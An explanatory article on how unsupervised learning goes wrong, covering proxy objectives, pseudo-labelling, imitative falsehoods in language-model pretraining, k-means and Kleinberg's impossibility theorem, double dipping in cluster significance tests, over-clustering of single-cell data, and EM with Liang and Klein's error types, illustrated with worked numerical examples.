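# Errors in unsupervised learning: how models trained without labels come to learn wrong categories and wrong predictions

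## How a model learns without being given the answers

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data that nobody has labeled with correct answers. Given ten thousand photographs or a vast collection of text, a program has to find groups, regularities or good predictions without being told what any item is. Biologists use it to sort pictures from wildlife cameras, and factories use it to spot defective parts. AI companies use it for the first stage of training a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which word comes next. It is attractive mainly because it is cheaper, since raw data are plentiful and labeling takes experts' time. But because the program is never given a correct answer, it has to train on a substitute measure of correctness, and its score on that measure can improve while its answers stay wrong or get worse.

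### Models, losses and training steps

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, which range from one or two in a toy model to billions in a large language model. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, introduces these concepts with the example of a detector whose sensors record the energy that passing particles leave behind. The input x is the list of sensor readings. The label y is the right answer, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. It is available because a simulator generated the examples and recorded which particle made each one. The model f, with parameters φ, produces a guess f(x), and a loss measures how far off the guess is, for instance by the squared difference (y − f(x))².

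Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, a little at a time. Each step works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it:

new φ = old φ − λ × (slope of the average loss at the old φ)

The learning rate, λ, sets the size of the step. In a simple example, a detector has one sensor and the model has one parameter, f(x) = φx, starting at φ = 0.1. A proton, labelled 1, gives a reading of 3. The guess is 0.3, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the slope is −2 × 3 × 0.7 = −4.2. With λ = 0.05, the parameter moves to 0.31, the guess to 0.93 and the loss to about 0.005. The new guess is better only because the label is 1, and a label of 0 would have made the same procedure lower the parameter.

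Without the label, the model has only the reading of 3. In the notation of Duarte and colleagues, the loss changes from L(y, f(x)) to L(x, f(x)), so it depends only on the input and the model. The quantity that training optimises in place of correctness is called the proxy objective. One common choice is reconstruction, in which the model compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the copy. The short list is a representation, which people then use for other tasks, such as telling particles apart. Duarte and colleagues caution that a representation good for reconstruction is not guaranteed to be the best one for another task, and this applies to every method in this family.

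### Where the training signal comes from

A model can learn from the structure of the data as a whole. Clustering sorts data points into groups whose members resemble each other by some chosen measure, and the loss reflects how loose the groups are. The k-means algorithm, for example, uses the squared distance from each point to the average of its group. Density estimation fits a probability distribution to the data. The model assigns a probability f(x) to each possible data point, and the loss for a point that actually occurred is −log f(x), which is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever the data contain and, because probabilities must sum to one, lowers the probability of everything else. Taken to the limit, as Duarte and colleagues point out, a flexible enough model puts all its probability on the training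 examples, which gives the best possible loss on those examples but makes the model useless for new ones.

A second source is a piece of the data, or an altered copy of it. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2025 survey, divides these methods into two families. In the first, the model predicts a hidden part of the input, such as a missing word in a sentence or a missing patch in a picture. In the second, software makes two altered versions of one input, such as two random crops of a photograph, and the model learns to give them similar representations while keeping those of other photographs apart. Researchers call such an exercise a pretext task. *Evolutionary Machine Learning meets Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also uses the name "proxy task" and contrasts it with the downstream task, the job the user cares about. Researchers train a model to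 fill in missing words in the hope that it will learn something about language, not because they need the words themselves.

The remaining source is the model's own output. A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as if it were the correct answer in further training. A related method for language models samples many answers to one question and rewards those that match the most frequent answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this method, which is that answers that agree with one another are more likely to be right. This is often true, but when the most frequent answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating its own mistake.

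When a model learns to predict a word hidden from a sentence, the target comes from the text and stays the same throughout training. A pseudo-label is f(x) computed with an earlier setting of the model's parameters, so the target changes as the parameters change. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences from a small number of labelled comparisons, updates its pseudo-labels in rounds. The current model produces the labels, they stay fixed for a set number of passes through the data, and then the newly trained model replaces them all. A mistake by the model in one round can become a target in the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the usual term, confirmation bias, for the way training on a wrong prediction strengthens it.

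The damage from training on changing labels depends partly on how long the model trains between relabellings. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model labelled speech recordings for features such as emotion and emphasis, trained on its own labels, and labelled the recordings again. When it made 50 passes through the data between relabellings, label accuracy in one of the emphasis tests fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false alarms. Ten passes gave the most consistent results. Training on changing labels can therefore still work, but longer training, which would normally be expected to help, can make the labels worse.

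These sources overlap somewhat. In two-crop training, the model also produces the representation of the second crop, so this target also changes during training. That is one reason such training can end with the same representation for every image. The fact that both crops came from one photograph stays fixed. Self-labelling can also use fixed information from outside the model. In *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026), a model proposes the outlines of objects in video, and evidence from movement, which does not depend on those proposals, confirms or corrects them.

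### When the target is a true record of a false statement

Language-model pretraining, the first and general stage of training, takes its targets from real text. The model reads the start of a passage and predicts the next word, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. He and colleagues contrast this with voting, noting that unlabelled text supplies a ground truth that does not depend on the model's internal state. The model can lower its loss only by giving the actual next word a higher probability.

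But the training text only records what people wrote. If a web page claims that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, then "arthritis" is the correct next word, and a model that predicts it has done its training task well. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes predicting how a text will continue from modelling the world accurately. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call false answers that are likely under the training text "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, which is what one would expect if fitting the text more closely also means repeating its popular errors. This trend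 is more informative than the 58 percent score, which doesn't measure the everyday reliability of these old models, because Lin and colleagues filtered out many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

The paper also describes a different kind of error. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812. The correct product is 152,643, and no large body of text gives 14812 as the answer. The model had not learned multiplication well enough. Fitting the text more closely should correct the arithmetic but make the claim about knuckles more likely.

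In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat pretraining as density estimation and prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model fitted to error-free text will still generate errors. Their clearest example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person to a date, so if a birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model can only spread its probability over plausible dates, most of which are false. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to give false dates for at least 20 percent of birthdays. A model that always produced "I don't know" would avoid these errors but fit the text very poorly.

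### Three senses of "wrong"

In an invented example, a user wants to sort unlabelled photographs of foxes and hares into two groups, one for each species. Half the animals of each species stand on snow and half on grass. Software describes each photograph by two numbers, the whiteness of the background (10 for snow, 0 for grass) and the length of the ears (4 for a hare, 0 for a fox). A clustering program then searches for the two groups with the lowest loss, which here is the average squared distance from a photograph to the centre of its group.

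| Grouping | Loss, whole photographs | Loss, photographs cropped to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| By background | 4 | 4 |
| By species | 25 | 1 |

With whole photographs, a group of foxes contains both snow and grass, so each picture lies 5 units from the centre and the loss is 25. A group of snow pictures contains both ear lengths, so each picture lies 2 units from the centre and the loss is 4. The program therefore groups the pictures by snow and grass. This grouping is the best one under the program's proxy objective, but it is useless to the user because it does not match the task. More photographs of the same kind or a more thorough search would not help.

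Cropping each picture to the animal removes most of the background, so suppose the whiteness of snow now counts for 2 instead of 10. Grouping by species is now the better solution, with a loss of 1 against 4 for grouping by snow and grass. But a program that happens to start from the snow and grass groups can stay there. Every picture is closer to its own centre (squared distance 4) than to the other one (squared distance 8), so the program moves none of them. The user gets the same useless groups as before, this time because the program stopped at a poor optimum of the proxy objective. Restarting it a few times from different groups would probably fix this, and the lower loss would show the improvement.

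As an example of the last sense, suppose a model that already classifies animals gives a picture of a fox on snow a probability of 0.6 for "hare" and 0.4 for "fox". Self-training takes "hare" as the pseudo-label, and the loss against that label is −log 0.6, or 0.51. After some more steps, the probability of "hare" has risen to 0.9 and the loss has dropped to 0.11. The loss against the true label, which the model isn't given, has risen from 0.92 to 2.30, because training has made the model more confident in a wrong prediction and lowered the probability of "fox" to 0.1.

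Of the three, the mismatch with the task is the hardest to identify, because it depends on what the user wants. Someone studying snow cover would call the first grouping correct. *Clustering* (2022), an introduction to the field, illustrates this with a photograph of plastic ducks that can be grouped in many ways, depending on which properties count. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested how well two methods grouped 9,532 pictures of people doing things by 40 kinds of action, 10 kinds of location and 4 kinds of mood. An established clustering method that takes no instructions scored 40, 36 and 25 percent. The paper's own method, which receives the criterion in words, scored 77, 82 and 79 percent. Part of that gap must come from the much stronger models behind the second method, but a method that returns the same grouping whatever the user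 wants could not have done well on all three criteria.

Grouping works better on real animal photographs than on the foxes and hares, though it still makes mistakes. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) grouped wildlife-camera pictures of 30 mammal and 30 bird species, after software had cropped each picture to the animal. Their best fully unsupervised combination used representations from DINOv3, a vision model trained without human labels, and did not need to be given the number of species. It scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 means that every group holds one species and every species is in one group. They could identify it as the best only because an ecologist had checked the species in every picture, and a user with only unlabelled pictures has no such check. Wolves and black-backed jackals still tended to share groups.

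When Markoff and colleagues switched to a method that splits the pictures much more finely, one of them inspected 643 of the resulting small groups by eye. About a quarter shared a biological trait such as age, sex or coat colour. A fifth shared something about the picture, such as infrared light, the viewpoint or the scene. Despite the cropping, wolves on snow formed their own group in all ten runs, with pictures from 31 camera sites. That split is unhelpful for counting species, but Markoff and colleagues suggest it could be useful to someone looking for seasonal patterns.

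## Clustering and the categories it imposes

The wolves on snow formed their own group because their pictures had similar representations. Every clustering algorithm depends on some measure of similarity, and changing the measure or the number of groups can produce different categories from the same data. This is easiest to see in k-means, one of the oldest and most widely used clustering algorithms, because its steps are simple enough to follow by hand.

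### How k-means works

The user first chooses k, the number of groups. The program places k starting centres, often on data points picked at random. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group. Its proxy objective, here called the cost, is the squared-distance loss from the fox and hare example, summed instead of averaged:

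cost = sum, over all points, of (distance from the point to the average of its group)²

Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances. Assigning a point to the nearest centre minimises its squared distance to a centre, given where the centres are. Moving a centre to the average of its points minimises the sum of their squared distances to it. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the sum is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, while a centre at 2 would give 17. There are a finite number of ways to divide the points, so the program must eventually stop.

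Suppose there are four beans. Two are 14 millimetres long and two are 18, and each pair has one bean weighing 1 gram and one weighing 2 grams. On a chart with length across and weight upwards, the beans are the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high. Splitting them by length puts every bean 0.5 from the centre of its group, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. Splitting them by weight puts every bean 2 from the centre of its group, for a total of 4 × 4 = 16.

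The split by weight gives a total squared distance sixteen times as large, yet k-means can get stuck there, as it could with the snow and grass groups. If the two starting centres are the two short beans, each long bean joins the short bean of its own weight. The centres then move to the middle of the top and bottom edges. Each bean is now at a squared distance of 4 from its own centre and 5 from the other, so no bean changes group. Two of the six possible pairs of starting beans lead to this result. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about 1 in 59,000. A common refinement, k-means++, favours starting centres that are far apart, which cuts the chance of a bad start here from 1 in 3 to 1 in 34.

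More restarts don't help with the choice of units. If the user records length in centimetres, the rectangle is 0.4 wide, and the split by weight has a total squared error of 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. The split by length still has an error of 1, so the best grouping has changed even though the beans are the same. The usual advice is to standardise by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation. Here that turns the rectangle into a square, and the two splits tie.

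| Grouping | Cost, length in millimetres | Cost, length in centimetres | Cost, both standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| By length | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| By weight | 16 | 0.16 | 4 |

If the beans come from two varieties that differ in weight, and length depends only on how much water each plant got, then the grouping that minimizes the clustering objective with length in millimetres sorts the beans by watering. The user would get the right groups with length in centimetres, but only by luck, since there is no way to tell from the four pairs of numbers which measurement matters.

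Minimising the sum of squared distances to group means also tends to produce groups of similar spread. Take eleven points on a line at 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, and three more together at 13. The widest gap is between 10 and 13, and most people would cut there, which gives a sum of 110. Cutting between 6 and 7 gives about 68, so k-means with k = 2 should break up the long group and attach part of it to the short one. Mixture models, the subject of the next section, can give each group its own spread.

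### Choosing the number of groups

The cost can't be used directly to choose k, because it falls as groups are added and is always lowest when every point has its own group. For the four beans, measured in millimetres, the cost is 17 with one group, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, call such a measure "refinement-preferring" and point out that dividing by the cost of a single group doesn't remove this preference.

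A common rule of thumb is to plot the cost against k and look for an "elbow", the point after which adding groups lowers the cost only slightly. For the beans, the elbow is clearly at two. Other methods include silhouette scores, which compare a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and stability checks, which repeat the clustering on altered data.

K-means can greatly reduce the average squared distance from points to their cluster centers even when the data have no groups. If many points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in half, and the average squared distance falls by 75 percent. With k = 3 it falls by 89 percent, and in general the average squared distance with k groups is 1/k² of its value with one. The program returns k groups because the user asked for k. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature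 after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) notes that clustering algorithms produce distinct clusters even when every observation comes from a single population. A fall of 75 percent therefore means little until one knows how large a fall to expect from data without groups.

Some algorithms don't require the user to choose k, but they usually have another setting that plays the same role. Biologists who sort cells by gene activity often link each cell to the cells most like it and then look for densely linked communities. A setting called the resolution controls how finely the program divides the network. Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Clustering*, in a handbook for analysing such data, compares clustering to a microscope, on which the user zooms in or out by changing the resolution. This is a sensible way to explore the data. But *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states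 from single-cell data* (Sant, Mucke and Corces, 2025) describes users adjusting the setting until the clusters match their intuition. Clusters chosen this way can hardly count as independent support for that intuition.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might hope for an algorithm that avoids these arbitrary choices altogether. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no algorithm can have three properties that each seem reasonable. He treated a clustering algorithm as a function that takes a table of the distances between all pairs of points and returns a division of the points into groups. The three properties, usually called axioms, are these:

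- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
- Richness: every possible grouping of the points is the result for some table of distances.
- Consistency: if distances within the groups shrink and distances between the groups grow, the grouping stays the same.

A short argument shows why they conflict. Richness requires that the function put every point in its own group for some table of distances, D. Every distance in D is then a distance between groups, so consistency requires single-point groups for any table whose distances are all larger than those in D. Multiplying any other table by a large enough number makes all its distances exceed those in D, so the function must return single-point groups for the multiplied table. By scale invariance, it must return them for the original table too. The function therefore returns the same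 grouping for all data, which contradicts richness.

Any two of the properties are compatible, so the theorem doesn't make clustering impossible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. The stopping rule determines which property fails. Stopping at k groups violates richness, because no other number of groups can result. Stopping once the next two groups are more than a set distance apart, such as 2 millimetres, violates scale invariance. If the limit is instead a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, consistency fails, because moving two groups further apart can raise the limit and cause other groups to merge. Running k-means with a fixed k already rules out richness, so the theorem is mainly a problem for people who also want the algorithm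 to find the number of groups.

Six years later, Ackerman and Ben-David argued that the conflict came largely from how Kleinberg had stated consistency. They drew six tight groups arranged in three pairs, then shrank distances within the groups and stretched distances between them, as the axiom allows. Three large groups then looked better than the original six, because the change had improved the three-group clustering more. *Clustering Redemption* makes the related objection that shrinking distances inside a group can divide it into two clear subgroups, so that k + 1 groups become more natural than k.

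Ackerman and Ben-David therefore applied the axioms to clustering-quality measures, which score a proposed grouping of the data, instead of to clustering algorithms. Consistency then requires only that the score never get worse when distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow. A measure can satisfy all three axioms at once, along with a fourth, which requires that the score not depend on the identity of individual points.

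One of the scores they propose, the weakest link, is easy to apply to the beans. Any two points in a group can be connected by a chain of steps through other members, and the score uses the chain whose longest step is shortest. It divides the longest step in any of these chains by the shortest distance between points in different groups, and lower is better. With length in millimetres, the split by length scores 1/4 = 0.25, the split by weight scores 4/1 = 4, and the best split into three groups scores 1. Unlike the k-means cost, the score does not automatically improve with more groups.

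In centimetres, the split by length scores 2.5 and the split by weight 0.4, so the ranking flips as it did with k-means. Scale invariance protects only against multiplying every distance by the same number, which changing the unit of one measurement doesn't do. Ackerman and Ben-David's reply doesn't refute Kleinberg's theorem either. A program that always returns the grouping with the best score can still switch from six groups to three after the change they drew. They object that a good program should switch in that case, which seems right. But many scores satisfy their axioms, and someone still has to choose among them. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of clustering against which to judge whether a set of axioms is complete.

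### Testing groups on the data that produced them

A clustering algorithm returns groups even when the data contain none, so scientists check afterwards whether the groups really differ, usually with a significance test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The test is unreliable when scientists run it on the same data that produced the groups, a practice known as double dipping.

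A simple calculation shows how badly this can go. Draw 100 values from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split them at the mean, which is roughly where k-means with k = 2 would put the boundary. The upper 50 values average about 0.80 and the lower 50 about −0.80, a difference of 1.60. Within each half, the standard deviation is only about 0.60, because the cut has removed the other half of the distribution. A t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

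t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

A t of about 2 normally counts as significant, and a t of 13 corresponds to a p-value far below one in a billion. But all 100 values came from one population. The test is valid only if the groups were chosen without looking at the values, and here the values determined the groups. More data makes this worse, because the expected t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 values it would be about 132.

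Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show that clustering half of the data and testing on the other half does not solve the problem either. The second half needs group labels before the test, and those labels also come from the values being compared. In the example, 100 fresh draws divided at the old cut would again give a t of about 13. Gao and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets with no groups, clustered one part of each, and assigned the remaining points to clusters using their three nearest neighbours in the first part. The ordinary test still gave far too many small p-values.

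Their own method changes the comparison. An ordinary test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance would produce between two groups fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues compare it only with those that chance would produce in data sets where the algorithm finds the same two clusters. To work out which data sets qualify, they slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and determine at which distances the algorithm would still return them. In one of their illustrations, the centres are 4 apart and the clusters survive at any distance of 2.8 or more. The observed 4 is then compared only with distances of at least 2.8, which makes it much less surprising. (The full method also holds fixed some other features of the data, which makes the calculation feasible but costs some ability to detect real differences.)

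They tested this on blood cells that another team had sorted by type before measuring their genes, so the right answer was known. First they took 600 cells of one type, memory T cells, and used a standard algorithm to divide them into three clusters of 64, 428 and 108 cells. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. The corrected test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, which is no evidence of a difference. Then they took 200 cells from each of three different types. The clusters matched the types almost exactly, and the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the corrected test could still detect real differences.

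The corrected test can miss real differences. In a second example, Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters of the same species, the ordinary p-value was 0.004, while the corrected one was 0.59, which rightly gave little evidence of a difference. But three pairs of clusters from different species also had corrected p-values between 0.07 and 0.71, even though the clusters look clearly separate on a chart. A large corrected p-value is therefore weak evidence that two clusters are one.

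The method also assumes that the user knows how much members of a single population vary. For the 600 memory T cells, Gao and colleagues estimated this from 9,303 other memory T cells, which were available only because the cells had already been sorted. Most biologists cluster cells because they are unsorted, so they can't make this estimate the same way. Overestimating the variation is safer than underestimating it because it limits false alarms, but it hides more real differences. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) addresses this problem. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to several comparisons at once. Chen and Gao adapt it to one measurement at a time, which is closer to what a biologist needs to test whether a particular gene's expression differs between two clusters.

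### False cell types

These errors have attracted the most attention in cell biology. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell, which gives thousands of numbers per cell. Researchers cluster the cells, look for "marker genes" that are more active in one cluster than in others, and use those genes to decide what kind of cell each cluster holds. Bioconductor's *Chapter 6 Clustering* describes the clusters as proxies for actual cell types in the rest of the analysis. If an algorithm splits one cell type in two, researchers will probably still find significant marker genes, and may name a cell type that doesn't exist. The genes come out as significant for the same reason that the two halves of the normal distribution gave a t of 13.

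Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2022), in *Significance Analysis for Clustering with Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data*, simulated cells from a single population and found that widely used procedures divided them into several clusters. They propose testing every split during clustering. The program arranges the cells in a tree, from one group at the top down to single cells. Starting at the top, it measures how much each split reduces the sum of squared distances per cell, which is the k-means objective divided by the number of cells. For the beans in millimetres, the reduction would be (17 − 1)/4 = 4.

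To test whether the reduction is large enough, the program compares it with the reduction from splitting a single population. It estimates from the real cells how active each gene is and how the genes vary together, then simulates data sets in which all the cells come from one population with those properties. It splits each simulated data set in two and measures the reduction again. If the real reduction clearly exceeds the simulated ones, the program keeps the split and moves on to the two branches. Otherwise it leaves the cells together.

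*Significance Analysis for Clustering Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data* (2023), a blog post that works through the code, applies it to demonstration data with 577 cells from each of two groups. The first split reduced the sum by 3,542 per cell. Forced splits of ten simulated single populations gave reductions between 848 and 1,140, about a quarter to a third as large, even though there were no groups to find. Someone who saw only a reduction of 1,000 might well have concluded that the groups were real. In the demonstration data, the program found only two clusters.

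A large tree contains many possible splits, and testing each at the usual 5 percent level would accept some false ones. To limit the chance of even one false split in the whole tree, the program uses a stricter threshold for smaller branches. A branch with a tenth of the cells is tested at about a tenth of the threshold used for the full tree. According to the blog post, the paper recommends setting the limit at 25 percent, which is rather lenient for claiming a new cell type.

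In the 2023 journal version, Grabski and colleagues applied the method to two large published collections, the Human Lung Cell Atlas and an atlas of the mouse cerebellar cortex. They found several cases where the published clusters divided cells more finely than the test supported. The method also recovered cell types that experiments had confirmed, which matters because a test that merged everything would also report over-clustering. A rejected split doesn't prove that the cells are identical, since a real difference may be too small to detect. The test can also keep a false split if real cells of one type vary in ways that the simulated ones don't.

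More recent methods check for over-clustering in other ways. DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing*, add made-up genes that carry no information about cell type. These go through the same clustering and tests as the real genes, so any difference they show between clusters is a product of double dipping, and real genes have to show a stronger one. CHOIR, a method from Sant and colleagues, uses classifiers to tell clusters apart and merges clusters that they can't separate better than chance. According to the published version of the CHOIR paper (2025), most popular clustering tools still don't test their results for significance.

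Splitting too finely can also hide a real effect. *Robust identification of perturbed cell types in single-cell RNA-seq data* presents a method for measuring how much a condition, such as a disease, changes each type of cell. The paper simulated 4,000 cells of two types, with a true difference of 4 between the conditions in both types, and clustered them by k-means with increasing values of k. As k rose, the typical difference measured within a cluster fell towards zero. If the condition changes cells enough, a fine clustering puts the affected and unaffected cells of one type into separate clusters, so neither cluster contains both groups to compare.

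Some cells don't form separate groups at any resolution, because they change gradually from one state into another. *Transcriptomic profile of embryoid bodies under hypoxia at single cell level* (2026) describes such a case in clumps of stem cells that are beginning to develop into different tissues. The study used a very low resolution to avoid small, spurious clusters and looked for settings at which repeated runs agreed. Even so, only 10.2 percent of the cells separated clearly from the rest. The other 89.8 percent formed a more diffuse mass in which some boundaries between clusters remained ambiguous.

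## Fitting hidden categories by likelihood

K-means puts every point entirely in one group, even a point almost halfway between two centres, and its cost favours groups of similar spread. A mixture model has neither restriction. It treats the data as a blend of several probability distributions, one for each category. In the usual version, each category has a normal distribution (also called a Gaussian) with its own average μ and standard deviation σ, and makes up a share λ of the population. The model then gives a data point x the probability density

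p(x) = λ₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + λ₂ N(x; μ₂, σ₂) + ...

where N is the height of the normal curve at x. The category a point came from is a latent variable, which means that the model assumes it exists but nobody observes it. Fitting the model means looking for the shares, averages and standard deviations that give the data the highest likelihood, which is the product of p(x) over all the points. This is density estimation, with −log p(x) as the loss. The user hopes that the right categories will come out as a by-product.

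### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two calculations, each of which is easy given the result of the other. It uses the average of each category to work out how probable each category is for each point, then uses those probabilities to recompute the averages.

Suppose a user has four fish, 10, 11, 13 and 14 centimetres long, and expects two species. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the species are equally common and lengths in each have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so only the two average lengths are unknown. The program starts with averages of 11 and 13 centimetres.

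In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each fish belongs to each species. At 11 centimetres, the first species' curve has a height of 0.399 and the second's a height of 0.054, so the 11-centimetre fish belongs to the first species with probability 0.399/(0.399 + 0.054) = 0.88. The probabilities for the other three are 0.98, 0.12 and 0.02. In the maximisation step, the program recomputes the averages, counting each fish in proportion to its probability:

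new first average = (0.98 × 10 + 0.88 × 11 + 0.12 × 13 + 0.02 × 14) / 2 = 10.66

The second average becomes 13.34, and the log of the likelihood rises from −7.16 to −6.86. Further rounds bring the averages to 10.56 and 13.44. K-means would give 10.5 and 13.5, because it counts each fish fully in one group.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave the method its name and proved that no round can lower the likelihood. Their proof starts from a rule that holds for any point x and category z:

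log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x)

Averaging both sides over the categories, weighted by the probabilities from the expectation step, leaves the left side unchanged because it doesn't contain z. The maximisation step chooses the new parameters that maximise the first term on the right, summed over all the points, so that sum can't fall. The second term is largest when the new category probabilities equal the old ones, which served as the weights. Any change in them makes it smaller (for the 11-centimetre fish it goes from −0.365 to −0.386), and because the formula subtracts this term, the change can only raise the likelihood.

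This argument does not depend on the true species of the fish. If the four fish were young and old members of one species, the likelihood would rise by the same amount in every round. Dempster and colleagues also note that the result does not guarantee that EM reaches the highest likelihood.

In some models, maximising the likelihood doesn't produce useful categories. If each category has its own standard deviation, the program can centre one category on a single data point and shrink its spread towards zero. The density at that point then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood, while the other categories cover the remaining data. Software can prevent this, but only by rejecting fits with a higher likelihood.

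### Liang and Klein's four errors

Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, sorted the ways in which such training goes wrong. They worked with language, where x is a sentence and the latent variable y is its grammatical structure. Training depends only on how probable the model makes the sentences, but the user cares about the structures. Liang and Klein divide the gap between the structures the user gets and the correct ones into four parts:

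- Optimisation error: EM stops at parameters that do not have the highest likelihood on the training data.
- Estimation error: the best parameters for a limited sample differ from the best ones for unlimited data.
- Identifiability error: several settings of the parameters tie for the highest likelihood even with unlimited data, and training may return one that is further from the truth than another.
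- Approximation error: even the closest of the tied settings gives wrong structures.

Approximation error can occur even when the model is not too simple, because the same model may have a setting that gives better structures but a lower likelihood. Training could find that setting with labelled sentences but not with unlabelled ones. Liang and Klein illustrate identifiability error, the subject of the next section, with examples and do not measure it. They study the other three types of error by experiment.

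They used Wall Street Journal sentences whose structure linguists had marked by hand. The simplest of their three models, a hidden Markov model, assigns a part of speech to each word. It resembles a mixture model in which the category of one word affects the category of the next. Its parameters are the probability of each category given the previous one and the probability of each word given its category. They trained one with 45 categories on 49,208 sentences. The second model, a probabilistic grammar, groups words into nested phrases, and they trained it on 7,424 short sentences. The third links each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun, and they trained it on 25,523 sentences.

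### When a better fit lowers accuracy

To isolate approximation error, Liang and Klein estimated the parameters from the correct structures and then ran EM from there without labels. In all three models, accuracy fell as likelihood rose. If the two had risen together, EM should have stayed close to its accurate starting point.

Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, had already found the same thing in part-of-speech tagging and measured how it depends on the amount of labelled text. He had 40,186 hand-tagged news sentences for training and another 2,000 for testing. He estimated a starting model from some of the tagged training sentences, then ran EM on all 40,186 with the tags removed. The program used a dictionary of the tags each word could have. The table gives the percentage of test words tagged correctly.

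| Tagged sentences for the starting model | Before EM | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| 10,000 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| 40,186 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

EM helped when there were no tagged sentences or only 100. With 2,000 or 5,000, one round helped slightly, but ten rounds left the tagger worse than at the start. Merialdo concludes that above 5,000 even the first round does harm, although at 10,000 the change is too small to show in the rounded figures. A fall in accuracy from 97.0 to 95.2 percent raises the number of wrong words from 1,365 to 2,183. The 77.0 percent at the top of the table overstates how well the untrained model chose between tags, because almost half of the words had only one possible tag. After ten rounds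 of EM on about a million words without any tagged sentences, the tagger was still less accurate than one built by counting tags in 100 tagged sentences.

Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, found much the same with other texts and tag sets. (Baum-Welch is the name for EM in hidden Markov models.) He suggests that EM tends toward a model of roughly the same quality wherever it starts, so it improves a poor starting model and worsens a good one. This fits Merialdo's table, where the last five rows end within a point of each other. That quality can be low. In one of Elworthy's test texts, when EM started with only a list of each word's possible tags, the model got at best 75 percent of the ambiguous words right. Giving every word its most frequent tag, regardless of context, got 89 percent.

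Merialdo recommends checking the tagger against held-out tagged text after every round and stopping when it gets worse. This is sensible but requires labels. As a substitute, Elworthy tried two measures that can be calculated without labels, perplexity (how uncertain the model is) and the average probability of the tags it chose. Neither correlated strongly with accuracy.

To find out what EM was changing, Liang and Klein fitted a second model to the changes. This model matched each new piece of predicted structure with the old piece it had probably replaced and identified the most common replacements. EM generally made the structures more regular, because the model can give regular patterns higher probability. In the hidden Markov model, one category at first contained only the "#" sign, but EM soon filled it with words like "Oct." and "Chapter", which also come before numbers. This category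 helps predict the next word, but it doesn't correspond to a part of speech.

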